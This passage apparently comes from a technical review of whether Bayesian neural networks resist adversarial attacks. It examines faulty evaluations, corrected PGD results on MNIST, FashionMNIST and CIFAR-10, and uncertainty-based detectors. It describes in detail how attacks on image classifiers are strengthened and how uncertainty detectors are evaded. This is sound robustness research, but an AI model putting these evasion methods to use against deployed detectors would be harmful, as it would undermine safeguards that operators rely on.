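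The code also clipped the noisy images' pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, although they ran from 0 to 255. This destroyed most of the images' content and made them all look alike, so the BNN gave them very low epistemic uncertainty. That made the detector look better than it was.

### Recommendations and checks

Feng and colleagues turn these findings into seven recommendations:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits the model. For a random model with a convex loss, raise the loss of the average prediction.
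2. Apply softmax once.
3. Freeze the normalisation layers at test time, but leave dropout and every other random component on.
4. Watch the gradients throughout the attack. They should not fall to zero.
5. Increase the radius and see whether the model breaks. If it does, look for masked gradients. If it doesn't, attack a deterministic network with weights taken from the posterior, or a few fixed samples.
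6. If PGD fails, try a stronger standard set of attacks, such as Croce and Hein's AutoAttack.
7. Attack everything the system relies on. If it rejects uncertain inputs, the attack should target uncertainty as well as accuracy.

A vanishing gradient in a BNN can result from rounding or from the cancellation that the cancellation theorem predicts for the exact posterior. Checking the gradients of the individual networks can help distinguish the two, since those gradients are also zero if rounding is the cause. If they are large and only their average is small, the cancellation may be real, but the attacker should still try larger steps and other starting points.

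The radius check can end at 0.5 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, because an attacker with that radius can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than always guessing one class, which gives about 10% accuracy on a balanced ten-class dataset. If the measured accuracy is much higher, the attack is faulty.

Athalye and colleagues list this among five signs of masked gradients:

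- Single-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the model's gradients beat attacks with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points within the radius, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger radius doesn't raise the success rate.

Random noise is therefore an easy control to run in any BNN evaluation. If noise of the same size does as much damage as the attack, the attack's gradient contributed nothing.

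A model can pass all five tests and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that had passed the checklist in its original paper. The defence adds learned amounts of Gaussian noise to the weights during adversarial training, so it is closely related to mean-field VI. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the network with noise kept 60.6% accuracy against 10 steps of PGD at radius 4/255, compared with 50.9% for the same network without noise. When the attacker averaged gradients over 25 noise samples per step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. This attack averaged the gradients of the loss across samples, so using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss might have lowered accuracy further.

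AutoAttack runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and halve it when progress stalls, one searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and one uses random search without gradients. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but two of the models, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them.

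In their comparisons, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step rule. Over 43 models, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Switching to the Carlini–Wagner loss lowered this to 50.4%, while keeping cross-entropy and using the automatic step size lowered it only to 54.0%.

AutoAttack is less thorough when a BNN draws new networks for each prediction. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that when AutoAttack detects a random model, it prints an easily missed warning recommending a special version. That version contains only gradient attacks, so it can fail when gradients are masked. Storing a fixed set of posterior samples would make the BNN deterministic and allow the full package to run.

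Transferring attacks from a deterministic network avoids some of these problems. When Feng and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD against Smith and Gal's dropout network, the gradients still shrank somewhat after the corrections, so they switched dropout off and attacked the single network that remained. They then used the resulting images as starting points for attacking the full BNN's uncertainty.

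### A shortcut through the posterior mean

Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, used a transfer attack that requires little computation against BNNs trained with mean-field VI. They set every weight to its posterior mean, attacked that single network with FGSM, and tested the resulting images on the BNN. They used the Carlini–Wagner loss because their networks were often so confident that cross-entropy gave no gradient.

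On MNIST, the method took 88 milliseconds to convert a batch of images, compared with 366 for FGSM with five posterior samples, a reported 4.2-fold speedup. The two attacks were about equally effective. On FashionMNIST, the method was as effective as FGSM with seven samples. The fairest measure of its quality is probably how often its gradient has the same sign as a reference gradient from 100 samples. The signs matched on about 70% of pixels, compared with 50% expected by chance. FGSM with 10 samples matched the reference less often, so sampled gradients are very noisy.

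The shortcut cannot replace a strong attack. PGD with 10 steps and two samples per step beat it on MNIST and matched it on FashionMNIST, and PGD with more samples was stronger on both. Running PGD on the mean network weakened the attack, because the extra steps exploited details of that network that the BNN did not share. Däubener and colleagues recommend the shortcut mainly for early comparisons of many models and for adversarial training. On FashionMNIST, adversarial training took 336 seconds with the shortcut and 3,549 seconds with 10-sample PGD, although PGD with five or ten samples produced more robust networks.

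The posterior mean makes sense for mean-field VI because its Gaussians surround a single solution. It would be a poor choice for HMC samples from different regions of the posterior. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in different orders, and averaging their weights would produce a network that computes something else.

### Attacks without gradients

Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, started from the theory that BNN gradients vanish, and asked whether an attacker could do without them. They tested three alternatives:

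- **ZOO**, which Bortolussi and colleagues also tried, passes its estimate of the gradient to PGD.
- **A surrogate network** is an ordinary network trained to imitate the BNN's predictions. The attacker runs PGD on it and transfers the images.
- **A genetic algorithm** begins with random changes that move every pixel by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. It scores each change by $-\log \bar p_y$, keeps the better of randomly chosen pairs, combines the winners by swapping parts of the image, and occasionally flips the sign of one pixel. After many rounds, it returns the change with the highest score.

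The experiments used fully connected networks trained with HMC, Bayes by Backprop and three other approximate methods, with 500 test images per dataset and radii of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for FashionMNIST, both well below the usual values. On MNIST, the genetic algorithm beat PGD for every inference method. The gap was widest for HMC, where the genetic algorithm found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images on which PGD had failed. Against HMC, ZOO did about as well as PGD, and the surrogate attack did better than PGD but worse than the genetic algorithm. On FashionMNIST, the genetic algorithm beat PGD by up to 30% for HMC, but PGD was slightly better for all the other methods.

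Yuan and colleagues conclude that gradients can mislead an attacker, especially when inference is accurate. But the attacks they compared differed in more than their use of gradients. PGD ran for only five steps and averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, while the genetic algorithm scored the averaged prediction, which is the correct objective. Like PGD, ZOO estimated the gradient of the expected loss, which may explain why it did no better. Athalye and colleagues also list a gradient-free search beating a white-box attack as a sign of gradient masking, so the result is better evidence that the PGD attack was weak than that the HMC networks had no useful gradients. Feng and colleagues later broke their own HMC networks with PGD alone, running it for 40 steps on the loss of the averaged prediction.

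## Measured accuracy of Bayesian networks under attack

Published robust accuracies for BNNs range from 97% to almost zero. Carbone et al. and Bortolussi et al. reported the highest figures, and Feng et al. measured the lowest after correcting the attack. The BNNs in these comparisons were not trained on adversarial examples, so any advantage over an ordinary network would have to come from Bayesian inference.

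### Early results and a random control

Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 test images from each dataset at radius 0.1, using FGSM and 15 steps of PGD. They averaged the gradient over 250 posterior samples. As a control, they moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, which requires no knowledge of the network. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Dataset | Inference | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
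|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST | VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Networks without a posterior were much less accurate in the same evaluation. On 1,000 MNIST images attacked with projected gradient descent, an ordinary network had 1.45% accuracy and an ensemble of 100 ordinary networks had 0.3%, compared with 89.8% for a Bayesian neural network trained with variational inference.

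In three of the four rows, however, random noise lowered accuracy more than either attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that vanishing gradients had made the attacks ineffective. They may be right, but that doesn't make the networks robust, because every noisy image lies within the allowed radius and an attacker could use the noise instead. Robust accuracy is therefore at most the lowest figure in each row, which is 85.0% for HMC on MNIST and 74.4% for VI on FashionMNIST.

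FGSM also lowered accuracy more than PGD in three rows, although PGD takes more steps and should be the stronger attack. Two of those gaps are a point or less and could be chance with 500 images, but the 8-point gap for VI on FashionMNIST is too large for that. Athalye and colleagues list both patterns as signs of masked gradients.

Noise lowered the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST by about ten points. The network was fully connected, so each pixel had its own first-layer weights, and the random weights on the always-black corner pixels may explain the drop. The VI network on MNIST, which was convolutional and shared its weights across the image, lost much less accuracy.

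### Bayesian and ordinary networks of the same design

Bortolussi and colleagues repeated the test using the same architecture for every training method, with a single hidden layer of 512 units. They estimated each gradient from 50 posterior samples and set the attack radius to 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for FashionMNIST. They also added an attack that used the Carlini–Wagner loss.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
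|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| MNIST | VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| FashionMNIST | VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |

Under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) were 53 percentage points more accurate than ordinarily trained networks on MNIST and 23 points more accurate on FashionMNIST. Networks trained with variational inference (VI) fell between the two on both datasets. This is the most favourable evidence for Bayesian neural networks, because the networks compared were the same size and HMC, which approximates the posterior better than VI, was also more accurate, as the cancellation theory would suggest.

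The baseline's robust accuracy varies between experiments, though. On MNIST, at the same radius and with the same number of PGD steps, the ordinary network from 2020 had 1.45% robust accuracy and this one had 33.4%. Robust accuracy with VI fell from about 90% or more to 50.8%. Differences in the networks' design and training caused these changes, with no change in the type of inference.

The HMC networks were also 6 to 7 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones. Bortolussi and colleagues found that among accurate ordinary networks, the less accurate ones tend to be more robust, so a fairer baseline for the HMC network on MNIST would be an ordinary network with about 91% clean accuracy.

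Against HMC on MNIST, 15 steps of PGD gained only 1.2 points over a single step. The Carlini–Wagner loss did little better. It loses its usual advantage if it is computed from averaged probabilities instead of logits, because the difference between a probability near 1 and one near 0 barely changes when the input changes slightly.

### Accuracy and robustness across a thousand networks

Both papers report a comparison of more than 1,000 networks with different widths, depths, activation functions and training settings. The researchers attacked each network with FGSM and measured how far its prediction moved. If $\bar p_k(x)$ is the averaged probability of class $k$ and $\tilde x_j$ is the attacked version of test image $x_j$, the measure is

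$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_k \big|\bar p_k(x_j) - \bar p_k(\tilde x_j)\big|$$

A lower value means greater robustness. Among ordinary networks with high accuracy, the outputs of the more accurate ones changed more under attack. Among BNNs trained with HMC, the outputs of more accurate networks changed less, as did those of wider networks. Bortolussi and colleagues think this supports their theory, since a wide and accurate BNN comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. BNNs trained with VI behaved more like ordinary networks. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that VI underestimates the spread of the posterior, which would make its samples resemble a single network.

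The measure is a poor guide to classification errors. A network whose prediction moves from 55/45 to 45/55 scores 0.10 and misclassifies the image, while one that moves from 99/1 to 60/40 scores 0.39 and still classifies it correctly. The researchers also chose a different radius for each training method, according to its average robustness, so the trend within HMC is informative, but the plots can't show how much more robust HMC is than ordinary training.

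Masked gradients could produce the same trend. More accurate networks are often more confident, so their gradients are more likely to round to zero, and a zero gradient gives the network a perfect score of 0. Feng and colleagues examined the attacks in the two papers and found zero gradients for a large fraction of images.

Bortolussi and colleagues then attacked the most accurate networks with ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Networks trained with HMC were again the most robust, and those trained the ordinary way were the least. But ZOO is a poor check for this fault, because if two nearby images both get a probability that rounds to 1, the difference between the outputs is zero, and so is the estimated gradient.

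The genetic algorithm of Yuan and colleagues, which needs no gradient estimate, was more effective than PGD against HMC networks on MNIST at the same radius of 0.1.

### Larger networks and a regularised BNN

Feng and colleagues review three more claims from 2021. Uchendu and colleagues trained the deep convolutional networks VGG and DenseNet with VI and claimed a marginal improvement over ordinary training. Pang and colleagues claimed surprisingly high robustness for VGG networks trained with Bayes by Backprop and with Flipout, a related method that draws the random weights differently. Neither group released its code, so nobody can check their attacks for the faults found in other work.

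Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to BNN training and claimed that it improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR, mostly at attack radii smaller than usual. Feng and colleagues used the code Zhang's group had released to train a fully connected BNN on MNIST, then ran both the original faulty attack and a corrected one on it.

| Radius | Attack | FGSM | 15-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Original | 44.23% | 11.38% |
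| 0.16 | Corrected | 24.04% | 4.22% |
| 0.3 | Original | 25.30% | 3.64% |
| 0.3 | Corrected | 8.63% | 0.04% |

Even at radius 0.16, where Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit, PGD with the original faults left only 11% accuracy, so most of the apparent robustness depended on using a single-step attack. The comparison doesn't include a BNN without the penalty, so it shows that the regularised network is vulnerable but not how much the penalty helped. Feng and colleagues say they found no significant gain.

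### The corrected attack on the HMC and VI networks

The most striking drop came when Feng and colleagues re-evaluated the MNIST networks behind the figures of 2020 with a corrected attack.

| Inference | Evaluation | Radius | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Original | 0.1 | – | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| HMC | Corrected | 0.3 | 95.89% | 11.62% | 2.19% |
| VI | Original | 0.1 | – | 93.6% | 93.8% |
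| VI | Corrected | 0.3 | 97.35% | 51.45% | 0.07% |

*Attacking Bayes* prints the reported and re-evaluated figures side by side, but they come from attacks of different strengths. The corrected attack used a radius of 0.3, so it could change every pixel by three times as much as the original attack, and it ran for 40 steps instead of 15. The table omits the radii, and only the appendix gives the new one. The table shows that these BNNs fail at the standard radius for MNIST, but not how much of the fall from 97% to 2% comes from fixing the code.

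Other results help separate the two effects. For the network of Zhang and colleagues, the corrections alone cut accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2% at an unchanged radius of 0.16. On FashionMNIST, Carbone and colleagues reported accuracies of 82.6% for HMC and 91.6% for VI under PGD at radius 0.1. Feng and colleagues trained their own convolutional BNNs on the same dataset and measured 6.7% for HMC and 5.5% for VI at the same radius. The networks differed, so this comparison is also imperfect, but a gap of more than 75 points is hard to attribute to architecture alone.

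A corrected attack on the original MNIST networks at radius 0.1 would probably leave more than 2% accuracy. The reported 97% can't be right as a measure of robustness, because noise alone reduced HMC's accuracy to 85% at that radius. The true figure could be anywhere below 85%.

The re-evaluation also gives no corrected figure for the later HMC network, which was trained differently and for which Bortolussi and colleagues measured 86.4%. Feng and colleagues list the figures reported in 2020, and their code excerpts come from a copy of the software released with that year's paper. The 86.4% remains the highest figure for a BNN that nobody in these studies has directly overturned, although the vulnerability of similar networks gives little reason to trust it.

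### Four inference methods beside ordinary networks

Feng and colleagues also used the corrected attack to compare BNNs with ordinary networks of the same design. They trained the BNNs with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field VI and function-space VI. They tested both a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, which was too large for HMC. The table gives robust accuracy after 40 steps of PGD.

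| Method | Network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FashionMNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Small | 0.57% | 6.73% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Small | 0.52% | 5.37% | – |
| Mean-field VI | Small | 0.64% | 5.50% | – |
| Function-space VI | Small | 0.60% | 5.45% | – |
| Ordinary | Small | 1.10% | 8.02% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | ResNet-18 | 5.20% | 4.40% | 4.23% |
| Mean-field VI | ResNet-18 | 0.36% | 4.32% | 5.25% |
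| Function-space VI | ResNet-18 | 0.39% | 4.60% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary | ResNet-18 | 0.39% | 4.64% | 4.74% |

Every accuracy is below the 10% expected from random guessing, which is possible because the attack pushes each image away from its true class. Among the small networks, the ordinary network was slightly more accurate than all four BNNs on both datasets. Among the larger networks, no BNN had a clear advantage.

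The 5.20% for Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST looks like a copying error. The table in *Attacking Bayes* lists the same clean and FGSM accuracies for dropout on both network designs, and 5.20 is the small network's 0.52 with the decimal point moved.

Testing with FGSM alone would have made Bayesian inference appear to improve robustness substantially. On CIFAR-10, FGSM left the ordinary ResNet-18 with 24.0% accuracy, compared with 26.5% for dropout, 37.2% for mean-field VI and 43.9% for function-space VI. This apparent gain of up to 20 points shrank to half a point under PGD. On MNIST, the small BNNs' accuracy under FGSM ranged from 2.6% for mean-field VI to 41.9% for function-space VI, but PGD reduced both to nearly zero.

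The standard radii are large enough to break almost any network that has not had adversarial training, so a modest advantage for BNNs could go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues therefore lowered the radius in stages. They also varied the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and number of training epochs, and plotted the highest and lowest robust accuracy at each radius. They found no marked advantage for BNNs at any radius. The results depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed at small radii, but the settings made almost no difference at the largest radius.

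That dependence weakens any small-radius comparison between one BNN and one ordinary network. It may also explain why the ordinary baselines from 2020 and 2022 differed so much. A study would have to tune both kinds of network and report the spread across several runs to show a real advantage at radius 0.1 on MNIST.

In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Arno Blaas compared a BNN trained with HMC to an ordinary network on MNIST and FashionMNIST. According to Feng and colleagues, he observed no difference in robustness. They describe this result as the first negative evidence about BNNs in the literature.

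### How close were the HMC samples to the posterior?

Poor inference could explain why these networks failed. The HMC results are the best evidence against that explanation, but the runs on image data were short. Feng and colleagues discarded the first 100 samples while the chain settled and kept the next 100. To save memory, they also used only 10,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images.

The length of each HMC trajectory matters as well as the number of samples. This length is the simulated time the particle moves before the algorithm records a sample, and it equals the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

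| Study | Samples | Steps per sample | Step size | Simulated time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone and colleagues | 750 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Bortolussi and colleagues | 250 | 20 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Feng and colleagues | 100 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

In the last row, a weight that the data do not constrain moves by about 0.02 per sample if the momentum has unit variance, the usual choice. The direction is random each time, so the weight drifts by only about $0.02 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.2$ over 100 samples. The share of the posterior this covers depends on the width of the prior. The samples may well be so similar that the BNN behaves almost like a single network, and its failure would then be weaker evidence about the exact posterior.

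The chain of Bortolussi and colleagues moved 25 times as far per sample, and its network is the only one without a corrected evaluation. The 2020 chain also moved further than that of Feng and colleagues, but its network failed under the corrected attack, so longer trajectories were not enough to protect that BNN at radius 0.3.

*Attacking Bayes* also gives two clean accuracies for HMC on MNIST. The main results list 99.26%, but the appendix gives around 96% for the chosen settings. The higher figure is close to those of the other methods, which would be surprising after a short run on a sixth of the data. The paper also reports 100,000 parameters, but the layer sizes in its appendix imply more than 400,000. Neither discrepancy changes the main result, because the accuracy of 0.57% under attack is far below both clean figures.

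Better inference brought little benefit in these tests. Under PGD, HMC matched the three less compute-intensive methods on MNIST and beat them by about one point on FashionMNIST, where the ordinary network did better still. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC far more thoroughly, and their BNN did much worse than an ordinary network on heavily pixelated images. Pixelation is a fixed corruption, not an attack, so this result doesn't measure adversarial robustness, but it is a reason not to expect much from exact inference. Feng and colleagues consider the robustness of larger BNNs trained with HMC an open question, because running HMC on them would take a supercomputer.

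### The effect of the prior

The posterior also depends on the prior, so a BNN with a bad prior could still be vulnerable even with exact inference. Blaas and Roberts studied this in 2021 with a three-layer, fully connected network trained with mean-field VI. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, a narrow prior gave the network a small Lipschitz constant and made it more robust, but the network could not fit the data. A wide prior had the opposite effect.

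The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Its link to robustness runs through the margin $m(x)$, the score of the true class minus the highest other score. If the margin has Lipschitz constant $K$, no change shorter than

$$\frac{m(x)}{K}$$

can alter the predicted class. A small $K$ therefore helps only if the margin doesn't shrink with it. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, halving every weight divides both $m$ and $K$ by eight. The outputs then respond much less to an attack, but the attacker needs exactly the same change to flip the class. A prior that merely makes all the weights smaller would look good on the measure used for the thousand networks, which records movement in the probabilities, without making errors any harder to cause.

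Feng and colleagues tested BNNs at different radii, varying the prior variance and other settings. None of the variations made a BNN robust at the standard radius. This is fair evidence that simply rescaling the usual Gaussian prior is not enough, but priors with a different structure could behave differently.

Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, propose a prior that makes the weights within each unit compete. The weight from input $k$ to hidden unit $j$ has the distribution

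$$w_{jk} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; \tau^2 \lambda_j^2\, \xi_{jk}\big), \qquad \sum_k \xi_{jk} = 1$$

Here $\tau$ sets the scale of the whole layer and $\lambda_j$ the scale of one unit. The $\xi_{jk}$ are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution and divide the unit's variance among its inputs. With a suitable setting, most of the variance goes to a few inputs and the other weights stay close to zero. The scales $\tau$ and $\lambda_j$ have heavy-tailed distributions, so the weights of most units shrink strongly while a few units can keep large weights. Another term caps the variance to keep the sampler stable.

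Arnstad and colleagues report that networks with this prior show robustness under adversarial attacks and use far fewer effective parameters. Some gain is plausible because a unit that relies on fewer inputs is harder to shift. An attacker who can change every input by $\varepsilon$ can shift the weighted sum entering unit $j$ by $\varepsilon \sum_k |w_{jk}|$. If the unit's weights have total variance $V$ spread evenly over $p$ inputs, the expected shift is about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt{pV}$, and concentrating the same variance on $q$ inputs changes it to about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt{qV}$. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a unit that uses only 49 of them would shift a quarter as much as one that uses them all.

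The competition might also help with pixels that are black in every training image, because more of the shared variance can go to useful pixels, leaving less for the unused ones.

Neither effect requires averaging over a posterior. The predictions of a single network with equally sparse weights would be just as hard to change, so the right baseline is an ordinary network trained with a sparsity penalty. The attack should also target the loss of the averaged prediction, since the faults behind the earlier claims can make a BNN with any prior look robust.

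Priors can also come from large, published pretrained networks. Feng and colleagues point out that this creates another possible weakness, because an attacker without access to the posterior could still download the public network, find adversarial examples for it, and try them on the BNN. They suggest studying this in future work.

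## Detecting adversarial inputs by predictive uncertainty

A BNN that misclassifies attacked images may still be useful if it is uncertain about them. The system can compute an uncertainty score $s(x)$ for each input, answer only when $s(x)$ is at most some threshold $\tau$, and pass the rest to a person. This works only if adversarial examples lie away from the data and the posterior is uncertain there. An attacker who knows about the threshold has to cause a wrong answer while keeping $s(x)$ at or below $\tau$.

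### Selective accuracy

Feng and colleagues evaluate such detectors without fixing a threshold. They reject the most uncertain test inputs in steps of 1%, from 0% to 99%, and compute the accuracy on the remaining inputs at each step. The selective accuracy curve plots this accuracy against the rejection rate, and its average height is the average selective accuracy.

Half of each test set is clean and half is attacked. If the BNN classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly, accuracy starts at 50%. Feng and colleagues derive their reference values from the following cases.

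| Detector | First half of the curve | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: rejects attacked images first | Rises from 50% to 100%, mean 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Worst: rejects clean images first | Falls from 50% to 0%, mean 25% | 0% | 12.5% |

The means of 75% and 25% assume straight lines, but the true curves bend. When a perfect detector has rejected a share $r$ of all inputs, the correct answers are still half the original test set, and they make up $0.5/(1-r)$ of what remains. At $r = 0.25$ the accuracy is therefore 67%, where a straight line would give 75%. The exact averages are

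$$\int_0^{0.5} \frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 \ln 2 \approx 84.7\%$$

for the perfect detector and $0.5 - 0.5\ln 2 \approx 15.3\%$ for the worst. A measured value of 15% is thus already as bad as possible, even though it looks slightly better than the 12.5% in the table.

### Dropout variance

An early detector of this kind comes from Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They run an input through a dropout network $T = 50$ times, obtain a vector of class probabilities $p_t$ from each pass, and add up the variances of its components:

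$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \|p_t\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\Big\|^2$$

The score is zero if all passes agree. Feinman and colleagues combined it with a density estimate, which measures how close the input's last hidden layer is to those of training images in the predicted class. A logistic regression on both scores separated attacked images from clean and noisy ones with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Dropout variance alone gave lower AUCs. They trained the regression on examples of the same attacks used to test it, although they call their method oblivious to the attack algorithm.

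Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors, including both of these scores. On MNIST, dropout variance caught 96% of images from two simple attacks, with fewer than 1% false alarms. It caught 75% of images from their own stronger attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, and 95% of that attack's images on CIFAR-10. None of these attacks took the detector into account.

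Their first attempt to evade the detector failed. They treated "adversarial" as an extra class whose score rises with $U$ and attacked the combined model. The detector still caught 60% of the images. The variance depends on probabilities, which can change by orders of magnitude during an attack, so no fixed weight balanced the attack's objective against the size of the change to the image.

They then dropped $U$ from the objective altogether. If every dropout network confidently predicts the same wrong class, the variance will be small without any need to minimise it. They sampled $K$ dropout networks, froze them, and minimised

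$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_{j,i}(x') - Z_{j,t}(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_{j,i}$ is network $j$'s logit for class $i$, $t$ is the target class and $\kappa$ is the desired margin. The cap at $-\kappa$ keeps networks that the attack has already fooled from dominating the gradient, as they can when an attacker adds up cross-entropy losses. Once a network favours the target by $\kappa$, its term stays constant and the gradient comes only from the others.

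This attack fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time, but it needed larger changes to the images. The mean Euclidean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where people might begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which was still imperceptible. The images also fooled a second dropout network, which Carlini and Wagner had trained on different data, 90% of the time, or 98% at a mean distance of 4.23. They describe dropout variance as the only one of the ten defences that they did not completely break.

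The density estimate was weaker on photographs. For 80% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest adversarial example had a higher density than the original. On MNIST, an adapted attack evaded the density detector at a mean distance of 3.81.

### Why attacking accuracy also lowers uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues' own measurements contained a warning. They recorded how often dropout variance was higher on the attacked image than on the original.

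| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Basic iterative method, stopped at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Basic iterative method, run well past the first error | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Saliency map attack, which changes a few pixels | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The basic iterative method is essentially PGD without a random start. The two versions in the table differ only in when they stop. On CIFAR-10, the longer attack reduced the variance on almost every image, although it did not target variance.

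Suppose an attack on a two-class model lowers the probability of the true class from 0.99 to 0.01. The entropy of the prediction rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit when the probability reaches 0.5, then falls back to 0.08 bits. An attack that stops just across the decision boundary leaves the entropy near its maximum, while one that continues further makes the model confident in the wrong class. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) points out that epistemic uncertainty is only one part of this entropy and so cannot exceed it. An attacker who lowers the entropy far enough therefore evades detectors based on either measure.

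With ten classes, an attack need not lower the entropy. It could reduce the true class's probability to zero and split the probability equally among the other nine, for an entropy of 3.17 bits. Gradient attacks rarely produce this result, because the cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its current probability. The attack therefore pushes hardest toward the most probable wrong class, which increases its lead.

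Attacking the averaged prediction similarly reduces disagreement between posterior samples, because the attack concentrates on the networks that still predict the true class until they misclassify the input too. The networks may still predict different wrong classes, so attacking uncertainty directly can reduce disagreement further.

These effects also explain why early tests looked promising. FGSM takes a single step and often lands close to a decision boundary, and an attack that minimizes the change to the input ends there by design. In both cases the networks' predictions are likely to differ.

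### Would a better measure of uncertainty help?

In 2017, researchers used several measures of uncertainty to detect adversarial examples. According to Smith and Gal, Li and Gal used the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, and Rawat and colleagues used epistemic uncertainty. Li and Gal's measure is designed to capture noise in the data, not disagreement between the networks, but Grosse and colleagues note that it differed between clean and adversarial inputs even when the adversarial examples had high confidence. Rawat and colleagues compared four Bayesian methods and reported good detection. Feng and colleagues object that Rawat and colleagues tested only FGSM on MNIST, an attack that tends to leave uncertainty high.

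Smith and Gal argue for using epistemic uncertainty rather than entropy to detect adversarial inputs. They blended pairs of MNIST digits in the latent space of an autoencoder, which produces realistic but ambiguous digits, and pixel by pixel, which produces images unlike any digit. Entropy rose for both, but epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant for the ambiguous digits and peaked for the unrealistic images. A detector that uses entropy would therefore wrongly flag badly written digits as adversarial.

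They also show that Feinman and colleagues' variance score approximates epistemic uncertainty. Replacing $\log p$ with the first term of its expansion around 1, which is $p - 1$, turns the formula for epistemic uncertainty into $U(x)$. The approximation is rough. For two networks that predict 99/1 and 1/99, $U$ is 0.48 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.64 nats.

Their main experiment used photographs of cats and dogs. They replaced the last layer of a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet with dropout and a new output layer, and averaged 20 passes. The detector had to separate attacked images from a control group of clean and noisy ones. The table gives the detector's AUC at radius 5/255.

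| Attack | Entropy, ordinary network | Entropy, dropout | Epistemic uncertainty, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Only epistemic uncertainty did better than guessing. An AUC of 0.05 or 0.07 means the attacked images almost always had *lower* entropy than the control images, as expected from a strong attack on two classes. Rejecting unusually *confident* predictions would have worked very well in this test, but an attacker could easily evade that rule by stopping earlier.

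The AUC values for epistemic uncertainty are unreliable because the clipping error described earlier gave the noisy control images very low epistemic uncertainty. If half the control images were noisy and all of those ranked below every attacked image, the AUC against the noisy half would be 1. An overall AUC of 0.728 would then imply an AUC of only 0.456 against the clean half, which is worse than guessing. The code also left batch normalisation in training mode, which could help separate attacked from control images for reasons unrelated to the posterior.

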